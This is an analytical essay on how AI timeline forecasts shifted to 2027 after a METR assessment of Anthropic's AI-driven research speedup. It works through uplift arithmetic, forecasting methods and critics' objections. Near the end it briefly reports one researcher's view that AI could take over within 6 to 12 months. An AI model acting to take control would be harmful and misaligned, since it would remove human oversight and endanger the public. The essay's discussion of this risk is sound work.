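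Someone in the discussion replied with a prediction that AI would gradually take on more coding work until it did everything by itself, which would make uplift a reasonable indicator of how close AI is to working alone. The reader answered that planning a program and giving an AI one part of it is different from asking an AI to make a system do something and letting it plan everything. Managers who can code might soon be able to work the second way, but a company without coders may not have such managers.

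The reader suggested checking how much coding experience employees have at small companies that have successfully released software. This would help in interpreting the uplift estimates, which could rise either because engineers are faster or because AI can do more without them. The reader later added that the error could go in either direction. Programmers' uplift might stop growing while people who can't code start asking AI for whole programs, or top programmers might pass 32x long before a manager could do without them.

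Kokotajlo found it reassuring that three methods, based on coding uplift, time horizons and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three himself. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same date.

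Revenue may also be the least reliable of the three. According to the post, leading AI companies' revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several readers pointed out that a company can sell much more AI without getting closer to an AI that can work without coders, and that strong competition can hold revenue down even as capabilities rise. The AI Futures Project gives coding uplift the most weight.

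### From METR's estimate to a 1.7x speedup

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the forecasters an estimate of overall progress, so they no longer had to derive one from coding alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded on November 10 that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast.

Applying METR's 80 percent share for AI to a doubling of progress gives 1.8x. Two slightly different calculations give 1.7x:

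- **Starting from the benchmark result.** METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found a pace of 1.9x, and 80 percent of that increase gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72x.
- **Multiplying the causes.** If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, AI's share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74x. The other causes supply the remaining 1.15x.

The choice among these matters little compared with METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the overall figure.

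Lifland and colleagues emphasize that a 1.7x speedup of overall progress is much more significant than employees being 1.7 times as productive. With Greenblatt's constants, a labor speedup of 1.7x makes overall progress only 1.23 times as fast. A 1.7x speedup of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.05 times as fast, which takes a labor speedup of 2.05^(1/0.55), or about 3.7x.

The required labor speedup would be about 2.8x with an exponent of 0.7 and about 11x with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra's estimate of about 10x is much higher than 3.7x mainly because she starts from larger algorithmic speedups and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Under her assumption that labor and compute matter equally, a 2.05x algorithmic speedup alone would require a labor speedup of only 4.2x.

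METR's uncertainty matters just as much. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Greenblatt's constants give a labor speedup of 1.75x, almost exactly his private estimate from before the assessment. If progress is 3 times as fast, they give about 9x. A forecaster who expected about 1.7x can therefore keep that estimate and still accept METR's range, but would have to change it to accept METR's central figure.

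### How the forecasts moved to 2027

The result surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who made its most aggressive forecast, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The simple uplift model also implied a much smaller speedup. Three months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate takes coding uplift from 2x to about 2.5x. Under the assumptions in the first table, that converts to about 1.2x for overall progress.

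When a model gives a result less than a 4 percent chance, the model, the result or both may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues tested their model's parameters and structure for mistakes but found no firm explanation. They described this analysis as highly preliminary and published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They thought any errors in the post were very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

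In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This was a bigger change for Lifland, whose August median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. A reader of the August post had noted that Kokotajlo's probability was 23 percent at the time.

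Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, AI's skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
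| Extend the growth in uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives an early date because recent progress has already been faster than before, without assuming that automation will speed it up any further. For a similar reason, Greenblatt had expected to move his median for AI R&D parity from five years away to 2.5 if Anthropic's 4x proved to be true serial labor acceleration. He expected parity about a year after an Automated Coder. METR's central estimate implies 3.7x, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

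The date based on self-reported uplift is the latest, even though self-reports probably exaggerate today's speedup. Lifland and colleagues warn that the self-reports could make this date too early, but also that growth may be faster than the exponential growth the method assumes, because the next improvements should come sooner as AI automates more research.

The last method produces the earliest date and depends most directly on METR's estimate. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and the forecasters keep those in which AI's speedup matches METR's figures. This is a standard way to update a forecast, but 1.7x was so unlikely under the model that the remaining simulations rest on unusual assumptions. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If real AI had worse taste and produced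 the speedup in some other way, those simulations could be a poor guide to what happens next.

Lifland and colleagues found that the date moved later when they also required AI to have been speeding up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026. A rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the gain above 1x doubled about every 3.3 months. That is faster than the five-month doubling Kokotajlo had assumed for coding, but the gain had typically grown even faster in the simulations that matched only the November figure. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the May estimate, which is at least as hard to check as the November one.

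In August the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario. In November it calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the August figure combined many measures, including benchmarks and revenue. The group now considers progress ahead of schedule mainly because of METR's estimate for one company.

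### Objections to the 2027 forecasts

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people had changed their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but became less comfortable with that position after more thought and new evidence.

One of Tadepalli's objections concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. In the AI Futures Model, this step consists of more AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings the second milestone closer. Many people who expect slower progress disagree because AI may need data from other fields that faster research at an AI company wouldn't necessarily produce. METR studied how fast Anthropic improves its models and has no evidence about this step, so its report gives people who already expected such a bottleneck no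 reason to change their minds.

This is a good objection to the 35 to 65 percent forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It doesn't affect the forecast that AI will outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, which depends more directly on the trends METR studied.

The other objection affects both forecasts. Tadepalli repeats the argument that experiment compute probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI labor accounts for only 44 percent of it, AI makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labor speedup of 2.5x instead of 3.7x. This would still be much higher than the estimates from earlier in the year, but the forecasters would have to keep simulations with a much smaller speedup from AI and include the additional chips as a separate cause. If AI companies can't keep increasing experiment compute at the same rate, that part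 of the acceleration won't continue.

Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism. He thought AI companies had already been warning that progress was accelerating, so forecasters who changed their estimates a lot after METR's report must have underestimated the acceleration before. But companies have an interest in making their AI seem powerful, so forecasters had good reason to wait for an outside assessment before trusting them.

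Other well-known commentators also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause in AI development until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and governments to follow with an international agreement. Many others remained skeptical of such short timelines.

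Most of these new forecasts respond to the same report, so they do not independently confirm one another. The methods in the November update also overlap, because the self-reported uplift, the automation figures and the information behind METR's assessment all come from Anthropic. Benjamin Todd separately predicted that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year, but he also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be unusual or temporary, most of these forecasts will be wrong. A comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be a better test than another extrapolation from Anthropic's data.
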